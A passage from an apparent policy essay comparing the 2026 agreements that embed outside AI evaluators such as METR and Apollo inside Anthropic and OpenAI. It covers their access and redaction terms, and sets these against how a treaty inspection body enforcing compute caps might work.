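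The first two steps can be entirely public. A deadline would help with the third, because without one a secretariat could take a year to answer, and by then most news stories would be over.

### The evaluator agreements of 2026

AI companies have begun to test a small version of tiered access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), that it reported outside evaluators' findings in its own documents where "possible and relevant". Agreements announced in October and November 2026 let several evaluators work inside the companies and publish their own findings.

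| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access similar to that of employees | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with staff contacts chosen by OpenAI | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
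| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks studying OpenAI's alignment tests | No public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Tools for examining models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

METR's team has company computers and office space at Anthropic. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need approval to publish.

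OpenAI's terms are tighter. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

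Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety group Nightingale and was one of the two researchers who found the wiki activity, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Both views appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The critics seem correct about the promise, but Apollo's right to report a refusal is worth copying because it gives readers some idea of what is missing.

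A separate METR study of Anthropic shows how much evidence redactions can remove. METR reviewed internal data from August to October and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

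METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). An independent panel could likewise compare a treaty secretariat's public reports with the confidential versions and tell the public if they give a different picture.

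### How a treaty body would differ

These evaluators work under contracts that a company offered. A treaty body's access would rest on law, and it would continue after the first four months, even if a report embarrassed the company. The inspected company wouldn't choose the inspectors or decide which staff they could question. The treaty would define the redaction categories, and someone other than the company would settle disputes about them.

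The treaty body would also have a narrower job than METR and Apollo, which want to read so much partly because they are asking open-ended questions about how models behave. An inspector enforcing a cap of 10^26 FLOP mostly needs chip counts, power readings and samples of the work. But working out a run's size from the model also requires the number of parameters, which Anthropic's terms presumably exclude as part of the architecture that METR can't see. A treaty would have to let a sealed computer read that number, even if no inspector ever did.

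Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR keeps the embedded team's work from its other staff, including those with separate projects at Anthropic. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. A secretariat would need stricter controls than these, since it would hold data from every large developer and some of its staff might come from a rival state.
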